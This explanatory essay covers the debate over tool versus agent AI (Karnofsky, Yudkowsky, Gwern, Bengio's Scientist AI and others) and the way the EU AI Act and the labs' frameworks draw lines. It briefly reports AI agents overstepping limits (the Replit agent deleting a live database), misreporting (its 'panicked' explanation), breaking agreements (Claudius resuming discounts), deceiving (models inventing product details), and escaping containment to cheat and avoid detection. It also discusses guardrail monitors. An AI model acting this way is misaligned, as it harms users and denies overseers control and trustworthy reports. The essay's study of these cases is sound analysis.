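Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had raised a related problem a year earlier. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, he pointed out that a trivial "master" program could turn a powerful adviser into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone connects it to the car, and he thought making that connection was neither easy nor tempting. He was more worried about a person using the adviser to gain control of the world.

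Events have supported Karnofsky's view that a system could be quite general without acting, and Tallinn's that developers would probably make such systems act. The first version of ChatGPT could handle a very wide range of requests but only produced text. Developers then found it easy and tempting to connect language models to programs much like the one Tallinn described. An example is the data agent, which writes a query, reads the result and writes another.

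### Yudkowsky's reply and Karnofsky's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that an instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else is easy to state in English but very hard to turn into a program. Even Google Maps can't compare every route. A standard method, A* search, decides which place n to explore next by giving each one a score:

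f(n) = g(n) + w × h(n)

Here g(n) is the time needed to reach the place and h(n) is an estimate of the time from there to the destination. If w is 1 and the estimate is never too high, the method finds the quickest route. A higher w usually makes the search faster, but it may return a slower route. At w = 1.5, if the quickest route takes 40 minutes, the method returns one that takes at most 60 minutes.

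A question like "How do we cure this disease?" has no such guarantee. The answer would depend partly on which plans the software could easily generate. Yudkowsky listed four parts that nobody knew how to build: one that works out what the user wants, one that predicts the consequences of actions, one that finds good plans without trying them all, and one that explains the result.

The last part matters most for human control, because people can only judge a plan they understand. A chess computer's full reason for a move may be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a cancer drug, its users might not be able to check whether the resulting protein would fold as predicted.

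A rule for choosing explanations can also go wrong. If the rule favours accurate predictions, the software may choose one that makes itself come true. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that he will certainly die soon. He takes his own life in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the rule favours explanations that lead to good results, the software may mislead people for their own good.

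Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* argues that a harmful plan from a superhuman tool would probably look like a list of ordinary steps, such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician. People would have to rely on the tool's summary to know what the steps would lead to. Armstrong concludes that writing a trustworthy summary is nearly the whole safety problem.

Karnofsky's best answer was that developers could learn by experiment. The program would calculate a plan and display it, and people would ask about the plan's effects. They would adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and only then carry one out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that the program would need to identify which effects people care about. A plan to free up computer storage might delete everyone's music, and the program might not list this among the effects.

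Karnofsky pointed out that he couldn't read Google Maps' internal calculations either, but the map let him judge the route. He thought software developers had solved this problem many times, and that testing a program was faster and safer than trying to prove it safe before running it. Yudkowsky distrusted the comparison. He noted that the winning program in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings combined 107 algorithms, which made it hard to tell why it recommended a film. A commenter mentioned cryptography and Space Shuttle software as cases where developers try to establish safety in advance.

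Developers of language models have mostly followed Karnofsky's method of testing and adjusting, but they have nothing as clear as his route map. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) notes that even the companies that build the leading models don't fully understand how they work. A model can write an explanation of its answer, but the Replit agent's claim that it had "panicked" shows how little such an explanation may reveal. Drivers also find out within an hour or so whether a route worked, whereas the manager of the lamp shop might never learn that the report on northern sales was wrong.

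Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to deceive holds best for software that displays results in a fixed way, but a language model learns how to word its answers. When El and Zou rewarded models for pitches that simulated shoppers liked, some of the models invented product details, such as those of watch cases. This is a small version of Armstrong's problem, which concerns humanity's future.

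Karnofsky became more concerned about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once assumed experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, and had thought the difference between tools and agents was probably one of those reasons. He changed his view partly because he got to know AI researchers better.

### Gwern's economic argument

The writer Gwern Branwen accepts that people could build tool AIs but doubts that they would keep using them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that agents will be cheaper and more intelligent than tools.

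The first argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If human review takes a share r of the original time and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r) / s)

Suppose that a decision takes an hour, half of it for the software's work and half for human review.

| Software becomes | Total time | Overall speed-up | Further speed-up from dropping review |
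|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 60 minutes | 1× | 2× |
| 2 times as fast | 45 minutes | 1.33× | 3× |
| 10 times as fast | 33 minutes | 1.82× | 11× |
| 100 times as fast | 30.3 minutes | 1.98× | 101× |

The review takes 30 minutes however fast the software becomes, so the whole process can never run more than twice as fast as before. As the last column shows, the pressure to drop the review grows as the software gets faster. At first, dropping it doubles a firm's speed. Once the software is 100 times as fast, dropping it makes the firm 101 times as fast as a competitor that keeps its reviewers.

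Hiring more reviewers lets a firm handle more decisions at once, but it doesn't make any single decision faster. The delay hardly matters for a monthly retention campaign, though a slow decision is useless in share trading or an advertising auction.

Speed is only part of the calculation. Suppose that the lamp shop pays $2 for each review, 1% of the software's decisions are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes. A review is worth its cost if

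0.01 × 0.80 × cost of a mistake > $2

so the shop should keep its reviewers if a mistake costs more than $250. If the software improves until only 0.1% of its decisions are wrong, the threshold rises to $2,500. Better software therefore makes it rational to stop checking more kinds of decision. The shop will also tend to count only its own losses. If a mistake costs the shop $100 and a job applicant $5,000, the shop saves money by dropping the review.

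Gwern adds that people may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players use computers during the game, human judgment at first helped choose between the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made errors, such as clicking on the wrong square.

The advertising industry fits the argument well. Software sets bids without approval, and Microsoft has begun withdrawing a manual limit on them. But people still appeared to be involved in most of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled, and ExxonMobil requires approval for important data repairs. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change. The argument implies steady pressure toward agents, but not when a particular industry will adopt them. It is a warning against relying on tools to remain tools, not a recommendation of agents.

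### Gwern's intelligence argument

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to take no action except giving its answer. The agent therefore has all of the tool's strategies and some extra ones, and adding options can't lower the best available result:

best result with advice or action ≥ best result with advice alone

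If actions don't help, the agent can match the tool by declining to act. Gwern calls this a trivial proof and says it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time for the benefits of exploration to outweigh its drawbacks.

Suppose that the lamp shop's current ad earns $100 a day. A new ad has a 20% chance of earning $150 a day and an 80% chance of earning $50, and one day's trial shows which. On average, the trial day earns $70 (20% of $150 plus 80% of $50). The shop then keeps the better ad, which earns $110 a day on average. Over T days:

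- current ad only: 100T
- trial first: 70 + 110(T − 1) = 110T − 40

The trial pays only if the campaign lasts more than four days. Over 30 days it adds $260. But if a bad ad also permanently drove away customers worth $400, the expected loss would be $320 (80% of $400), and the shop should not run the trial.

An agent that knew all this would make the right choice. But the proof is about the best possible strategies, and training may not produce them. Claudius, for example, went back to offering discounts after agreeing to stop. Adding options also can't improve the worst available result, so the worst an agent can do is at least as bad as the worst a tool can do.

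Gwern has stronger evidence about learning. A system that chooses its own data may need far less of it. Suppose a shop wants to know the highest price a typical customer will pay, somewhere between $0 and $100, to within about $1. With prices chosen at random, this takes on the order of 100 trials. If each trial halves the remaining range, starting at $50, seven are enough (2⁷ = 128). Karnofsky's answer would still work here, because the software could suggest the next price and a person could test it. A person could easily run seven tests, but would slow down a system that needed millions.

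Many of Gwern's examples involve no action in the outside world. A neural network can learn which part of an image to examine closely, or how long to work on a question. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions missing from its human data. It played these games on a simulated board, and a player could choose to use the finished program only for advice. The examples are good evidence that a system learns better if it can act during training, but they don't establish that anyone must let the finished system act.

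Gwern also warns that a tool may contain something like an agent. Gwern considered this mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, imitated agents convincingly.

### Four positions from 2025

Four works published between February and April 2025 addressed how independent AI should be. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions but has no goals. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, argued against combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected people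 to stay in control.

| Position | What is possible | What is likely | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Very capable AI that predicts without pursuing goals | Current training gives some systems goals that nobody intended | Build goal-free AI for research and to check agents |
| Aguirre | Powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties | People lose control of systems that have all three | Keep such systems from being built |
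| Mitchell and colleagues | Useful agents over which people keep some control | Risks to people grow as they hand over control | Stop short of full autonomy |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Control by many methods besides approving each step | AI spreads over decades and people remain in charge | Make institutions more resilient |

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one of the components of agency is enough to eliminate it, but they restrict two to be safer. Their system would have no lasting goals, and its only "actions" would be calculating the probabilities of answers. It would form theories about what causes the data it sees, and weigh each theory's answer by how probable the theory is:

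P(answer) = sum of P(answer if the theory is true) × P(theory given the data)

The lamp shop's manager might ask whether bringing back the discount would raise sales in the North.

| Theory of why recorded sales fell | Probability of the theory | Chance that the discount would help, if the theory is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discount ended | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| A rival opened nearby | 30% | 30% | 9% |
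| The new checkout made orders hard to match | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

The answer is about 64%. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would give 90%. The manager also learns that the record may be faulty, which the data agent's report left out. But the method works only if the software generates the right theories. If none of them had involved the checkout, the answer would have been too high.

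In July 2026, LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build this system, published a paper making a mathematical case for the system's safety. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's summary of the paper, argues that models can pick up unwanted goals by imitating people or by learning to win users' approval, and calls the result "implicit agency". Two design choices are meant to prevent this. The system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it can study human opinions without adopting them. Its training also never rewards the real-world consequences of its answers, a property the paper calls *consequence invariance*.

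Suppose a model predicts that a shop will run out of lamps, and customers who read the prediction rush to buy them until they sell out. If training rewards predictions that come true in this way, the model learns to cause shortages. Under consequence invariance, training would not reward the model for the rush its prediction caused. Consequence invariance also responds directly to the 2012 example of the patient whose despair makes the prediction come true.

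The paper concludes that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers. This result about a design doesn't establish that a large trained model would meet the conditions. Bengio and colleagues had themselves discussed how a Scientist AI might acquire agency by accident or through deliberate changes.

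Accurate predictions can also affect the world without any hidden goal. Gwern points out that even Google Maps changes the traffic it predicts, because many drivers follow its directions, and a shortcut it recommends to everyone can become congested.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that a Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail that checks the actions of other systems, however they were built. Suppose a firm's agents attempt 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. If the guardrail catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, people would have about 110 blocked actions to review each day instead of 10,000, and a harmful action would get through about every two days.

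Bengio thinks the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. That requires expensive training on the scale of the leading models. LawZero first aimed to demonstrate the method and persuade governments, donors or AI companies to fund further work. It initially planned to use open-source models for training, so the guardrail might inherit some of their faults, much as Claudius's AI manager shared Claudius's blind spots. In the long term, LawZero plans to train the system from scratch.

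BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million and has since secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the two countries. The money will help pay for computing power in Canada and an office in Berlin. HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume* reports that Bengio told Fortune he had become very confident that AI without hidden goals was possible. LawZero's board includes Harari, who says today's AI is an agent.

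Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. These incidents support his diagnosis that current methods can produce unwanted goals, but only tests of a large Scientist AI could show whether his proposed method avoids them.

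### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and sees the main danger in systems that combine all three properties. A system that predicts protein shapes may be highly intelligent but narrow, and a versatile model that only gives advice lacks autonomy. He thinks such systems are much easier to control and could provide most of the benefits people want from AI.

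His proposal adds a third dimension to the grid of narrow and general systems. The bidding software is very autonomous but not general, so it would fall outside the overlap. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, has wide responsibilities and a lot of autonomy, but its losses suggest its competence is still limited. A more capable model in the same job could have all three properties.

A firm can make a system more autonomous just by changing its permissions, so a ban on combining the three properties is hard to enforce in each office. Aguirre's main remedy therefore applies earlier, through legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI models and stricter liability for developers whose systems combine the properties. A limit on training would still apply after a customer removed an approval step. But computing power is only a rough measure of ability, and better methods can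 produce a more capable model with the same amount.

Since 2025, developers have moved toward the overlap. The time horizons METR measures have grown quickly, and companies sell general-purpose models as agents. This supports Aguirre's expectation that competition will produce such systems unless somebody intervenes. The claim that people could not control them is harder to test. The escapes Bengio describes make it more plausible, but people discovered and responded to them.

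### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues rank AI systems by how much control a user gives up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. A fully autonomous agent can write and run new code without limits set by people. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to safety, privacy and security increase as users give up more control, and that less autonomous agents offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

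One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and realised it was wrong. A system with authority to respond by itself might have started a nuclear war.

The Replit incident supports their argument, since the agent could delete a live database without anyone's approval. However, a data agent with read-only access can't delete anything, even though it also writes and runs its own code, and a fixed budget limits how much money bidding software can lose. These cases suggest that risk depends on both autonomy and permissions, so a firm can sometimes reduce it without adding human approval.

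The proposal concerns what people should build, so the growing use of agents can't refute it. Evidence that unsupervised agents caused less harm than supervised ones would weaken it. The chess example offers some evidence of this, but only for one narrow task, in which human involvement began to cause errors. Nobody has shown the same for agents that run businesses.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does not have to be either a harmless tool or an uncontrollable agent. They compare it with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace and many jobs to become mostly about directing and supervising it. People could control AI through audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic shutdowns, as well as by approving each step.

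They also doubt that making models refuse harmful requests is enough. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user wants it for marketing or fraud, so some protection has to come from elsewhere, such as email filters. This fits the sales experiments, in which the same model could serve an honest shop or a dishonest one.

Fewer than one firm in five used AI in the American survey data, which supports their view of slow adoption. Lack of permission also seems to slow adoption, as with the marketing team that would not let AI run its work from end to end. But slow adoption by firms doesn't guarantee that control will change slowly, because a platform can automate decisions for all its customers at once, as the advertising companies have done.

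Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system will have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. Andon Labs put Luna in charge of a real shop without such a record. The case is a weak counterexample because the stakes were fairly low and the company wanted to learn what would fail. But it shows that an operator may accept the risk of an unproven system on behalf of other people, including its employees.

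One of their more easily checked predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The charity experiment, in which an AI model increased donations more than professional fundraisers did, counts against this prediction but doesn't settle the matter, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice.

### The four questions

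A tool can perform a narrow or wide range of tasks. Karnofsky and Bengio both want systems that answer questions about almost anything, whereas Aguirre would accept a wide range only if the system lacks high autonomy or high intelligence.

A Scientist AI used as a guardrail is a tool that only estimates risk. But if a firm lets an agent proceed whenever that estimate is low, the two together form a system that acts without human approval.

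A tool's user checks its advice before following it, and may depend on the tool's own explanation to check it. With a guardrail, software checks actions first, and people choose how much risk to allow and review the actions the software blocks.

Accurate advice can still do great harm, as Karnofsky recognised when he worried about a user who wanted to control the world. A person can reject a bad plan before it starts, but may be unable to undo it afterwards. The restriction to advice is also easy to remove, because anyone with access to a sufficiently capable tool could connect it to the kind of program that Tallinn described in 2011.

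## Where the EU AI Act and the laboratories' safety rules draw lines

A company needs a clear boundary between AI tools and agents if a legal duty depends on which side its software falls, though researchers can leave that boundary vague. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines an AI system very broadly and sets separate tests for manipulation, sensitive uses and highly capable models, rather than relying on the contrast between business tools and autonomous AI.

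### What counts as an AI system

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence its surroundings. The system may keep learning after release, but this isn't required. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the article with the latest changes.

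The AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" sets a very low bar. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system has enough autonomy if it produces an output that no person specified exactly, even when a person typed in all the input. This includes both a model that shows a marketer each customer's risk of leaving and an agent that runs a shop, and excludes only software that people operate entirely by hand.

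The ability to infer therefore does most of the sorting. The guidelines exclude two kinds of ordinary business software:

- *Basic data processing* follows fixed rules that people wrote, such as a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month. Software that only summarises and displays data also falls outside the definition.
- *Simple prediction* performs no better than a basic statistical rule, such as forecasting a store's daily sales from the past average. The smoothing formula that updated the lamp shop's northern forecast would probably count as simple prediction too.

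Logistic regression, the method behind the churn model, is harder to classify. The guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate well-established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". This could mean that logistic regression itself is not AI, or only that software for speeding it up is not. Elsewhere, the guidelines count supervised learning as an AI technique and give spam filters as an example. A churn model learns from customers marked "stayed" or "left" much as a spam filter learns from emails marked "spam" or "not spam".

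The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objects to both the wording and the reasoning of the Commission's guidelines. Its paper *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* points out that the Act treats the capacity to infer as the distinguishing feature of AI, yet the Commission excludes some methods that it acknowledges can infer. One reason the Commission gives is that people have used these methods for many years, which the ICCL considers irrelevant. The objection is strong, because how long a method has been in use doesn't change how it can affect customers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

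### Banned manipulation

Article 5 bans some practices outright. The ban on manipulation applies only if a system meets several conditions at once, as the German regulator explains in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
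3. People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that secretly steers readers toward sponsored books, like the one in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, may well meet the first three conditions. It would probably fail the fourth, because ending up with a different e-book is hardly a significant harm. A chatbot that sold high-interest loans could meet all four. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, so a lender could break it by using a prediction model to find people desperate for money.

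The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques applies to both narrow and general systems, whether or not they act without approval. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the autonomy the ban protects is the customer's. The ban covers "purposefully" deceptive techniques, and it is unclear how that word applies to a model that learns to deceive while being trained to sell, without anyone asking it to. A firm could not escape the ban simply by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's choice, because the second condition, distortion of choice, can be met by effect alone.

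### High-risk uses

The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to *high-risk* uses. One group is AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The other is the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to credit. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible.

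A system's classification depends on its *intended purpose*, which Osborne Clarke's text of Article 3 defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Advertising copy can therefore help determine a product's legal category.

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system advises or acts matters much less than what it is used for. Software that only recommends which loan applications to refuse can be high-risk, while software that spends a lamp shop's advertising budget without approval is not. The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list that only prepare material for a person's assessment, but the exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, as most software that scores customers or applicants does.

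### Models with systemic risk

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A few are classed as having *systemic risk* because their most advanced capabilities could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51 of the Act, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

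A common estimate of the number of calculations is

training calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from), would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. A model with 150 billion weights trained on the same text would need about 1.35 × 10²⁵, which is above it. A churn model with 20 weights, trained by going through a million customer records 100 times, would need roughly 10¹⁰, about a thousand-trillionth of the threshold.

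The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. *Recital 111* lists criteria for this decision, including the training data, the number of users, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can access. Autonomy has its most direct legal effect in this decision. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that AI agents are not a separate legal category, but that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates the underlying model.

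These criteria are hard to apply because customers can give the same model very different permissions. The recital doesn't settle whether the Commission should judge the tools that the developer supplies, those that customers have added or those that they could add.

### What applied in December 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties and added new bans. European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

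| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff training in AI, and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of all the rules above |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
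| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, authorities could therefore punish banned manipulation, but they could not yet enforce the high-risk duties against a firm that screened job applicants with AI. Even after December 2027, the amendments published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, exempt high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear how the exemption applies to software that keeps updating its own weights, as bidding software does.

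The Commission's AI Office supervises the most advanced models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, require them to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The office prefers to begin with technical discussions.

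With some exceptions, the amendments also put the AI Office in charge of AI systems whose provider developed the general-purpose model inside them, and of AI systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The office can inspect these companies' premises and copy their records. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. National authorities supervise most other systems.

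### Classifying four examples

A firm can work out its duties by answering five questions in order:

1. Does the software infer its outputs, so that it counts as an AI system?
2. Does it use a banned practice?
3. Is its intended purpose on the high-risk list?
4. Does it talk to people or generate content, so that the transparency rules apply?
5. Does it contain a general-purpose model with systemic risk?

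None of the four examples below involves a banned practice in ordinary use. The table gives the likely answers to the other questions.

| Example | AI system? | High-risk? | Transparency duties? | Systemic-risk model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales dashboard | No | No | No | No |
| Customer-prediction model | Unclear if it uses logistic regression | Not for subscriptions | No | No |
| Automated advertising bidder | Very probably | Not for lamps, probably for job ads | Only if it also generates ads | Not usually |
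| Marketing assistant on a frontier model | Yes | Not for campaigns | Yes | Yes, but the duties fall on the model's developer |

The *sales dashboard* is the clearest case, because the guidelines use one as an example. It shows total sales, regional averages and trends, and doesn't recommend which products to promote. A dashboard that ran the lamp shop's faulty query would still mislead the manager, just as the data agent did. If the vendor added a model that learned which products to promote, the software would become an AI system, but the Act would still impose almost no duties.

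Whether logistic regression counts as AI matters little for the *customer-prediction model* as long as it scores phone subscribers. If the model is AI, the firm has to support its staff's understanding of AI but doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Switching to random forests could remove the doubt by making the model more clearly AI, without changing what it does to customers.

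A bank might use the same formula to decide who gets a loan. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the AI Act's high-risk list, but the list covers only AI systems. The bank and its supplier therefore face some of the Act's heaviest duties only if logistic regression counts as AI. Data-protection law applies either way, but an applicant's protection under the AI Act could depend on one ambiguous sentence in non-binding guidelines.

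The *automated advertising bidder* learns from data and turns its predictions into bids, so it very probably counts as an AI system. While it advertises lamps, the Act doesn't require anyone to approve, see or limit its bids. But the employment section of Annex III specifically mentions placing targeted job advertisements. A platform with a special campaign type for vacancies could hardly deny that placing such advertisements is an intended purpose. The high-risk duties could therefore cover the kind of skewed ad delivery that Ali and colleagues found on Facebook, though only from December 2027.

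A platform with one all-purpose bidding product has more room to argue that the product isn't high-risk. If a customer changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the customer takes over the provider's legal duties. Under the amendments, the original provider must then help the customer comply, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. It is unclear whether an employer changes the purpose just by uploading a job ad instead of a product ad. If so, a small employer could become responsible for software that it can't inspect.

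The *marketing assistant* is certainly an AI system. If customers talk to it, they must be able to tell that it is an AI, and its provider must mark the text and images it generates so that software can detect that they are AI-generated. Its underlying model probably exceeds the computing threshold, so the model's developer must assess and reduce systemic risks. A shop that uses the assistant to write newsletters has none of those duties.

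If the shop lets the assistant send the newsletters itself, the assistant changes from a tool into an agent, but its legal category stays the same. If the shop instead asks it to rank job applicants, it may enter the high-risk category even though an employee still makes every decision. In Europe, an agent like Luna, which ran a shop in San Francisco, would be lightly regulated when ordering candles but high-risk when choosing staff.

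### The laboratories' capability thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have written their own rules for deciding when a model needs stronger protection. The rules depend on what the model could do, so they apply even if nearly all customers use it to write advertisements.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during the development of a Critical one.

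Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, makes a similar distinction for weapons. The lower threshold concerns helping people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. Both companies also have thresholds for automating AI research. Anthropic adds one for sabotage, which depends on the model's capability, how much people rely on it and what sensitive systems it can reach. Anthropic can therefore lower the risk of sabotage by restricting the model's access.

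The companies' thresholds are based on particular dangers, while the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations measures only the computation used in training. But each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether its models have crossed them, and can change the rules. The Act partly addresses this problem. According to the European Commission, most developers of the most advanced models have signed a code of practice on assessing and reducing systemic risks, and the AI Office can now intervene if their efforts fall short.

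A small share of dangerous requests can justify rules that affect everyone. If a model handles a billion conversations a year and one in ten million is a serious attempt to cause mass harm, there are 100 such attempts a year. They matter little if the model can't help with them, but if it can, its many harmless uses, such as writing newsletters, don't reduce the danger.

### Regulation by use or by capability

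Regulating AI by its use suits most of the business cases. The same bidding formula can be used to advertise lamps or job vacancies, but only the second use can keep someone out of a job. A capability test would not distinguish between the two uses and would probably cover neither, because the formula can do so little.

The most serious objection to regulating by use is that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. For example, legislators added the new ban on sexual deepfakes after systems that generate them had come into widespread use, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Some harms, such as those caused by agents that escape from a test, involve no intended use. The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a system goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

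Defenders of regulation by use can reply that the lists can grow. The European Commission notes that it must review the high-risk list every year and can change it without a whole new law. Updating the list works well for unfair scoring, where complaints build up and an authority can correct the practice, but badly if the first case is a catastrophe. The duties for models with systemic risk begin earlier, because developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one.

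Regulation by capability can burden developers of models that people mostly use for routine work, and still miss smaller systems that harm people. The language models that El and Zou trained to sell products had about eight billion weights each. Even training such a model on 36 trillion tokens would take only 1.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a sixth of the threshold. Yet a model of that size can learn to invent product details.

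The best reply is that capability rules are meant for a few very large dangers, not false product descriptions. They put the duty on a handful of developers instead of thousands of customers. Like the limits on computing power that Aguirre proposes, they still apply when a customer removes an approval step. The computing threshold is only a first filter, since the Commission can change it or designate a smaller model. Testing directly for dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but such tests can fall behind the models, as METR has struggled to find hard enough tasks.

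The two approaches therefore work better together. The deepfake ban combines them in one rule. Developers may build a model able to generate such images, but they may not sell a system designed for that purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the images. Legislators could write a similar rule for agents that would let a company develop an agent able to delete a live database, but not sell it without reliable limits on its access.

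Neither the EU AI Act nor the laboratories' safety rules currently focus much on the permissions AI systems are given in everyday business. This is reasonable when the firm bears the losses itself, as with a wasted advertising budget, but harder to defend when an unsupervised agent can send false claims to 200,000 people, none of whom is harmed enough for the Act's manipulation ban to apply.

### The four questions

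The Act defines a general-purpose model by the wide range of tasks it can perform, but doesn't specify how many tasks are enough. The developer of any such model has some duties, and heavier ones apply only if the model also has advanced capabilities.

The European Commission's guidelines separate advising from acting in the same place as the two-step definition used here. Under both, a recommendation becomes a decision when software applies it automatically. However, the guidelines count both recommendations and decisions as outputs of an AI system. The amended Act includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technical codes, but the codes only describe which systems an outside assessor is qualified to check.

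A person must be able to oversee a high-risk system and stop it, but usually doesn't have to approve each action. Such oversight is possible even for software that bids in thousands of auctions a minute. The person would need to see who received a job ad, as well as how much it cost, to notice that it had reached only men.

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Its definition of a *serious incident* includes death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A job ad that unlawfully excluded women could qualify, while a shop's losses from a bad discount would not. An authority can order a company to withdraw a system from sale, but this only prevents further harm.
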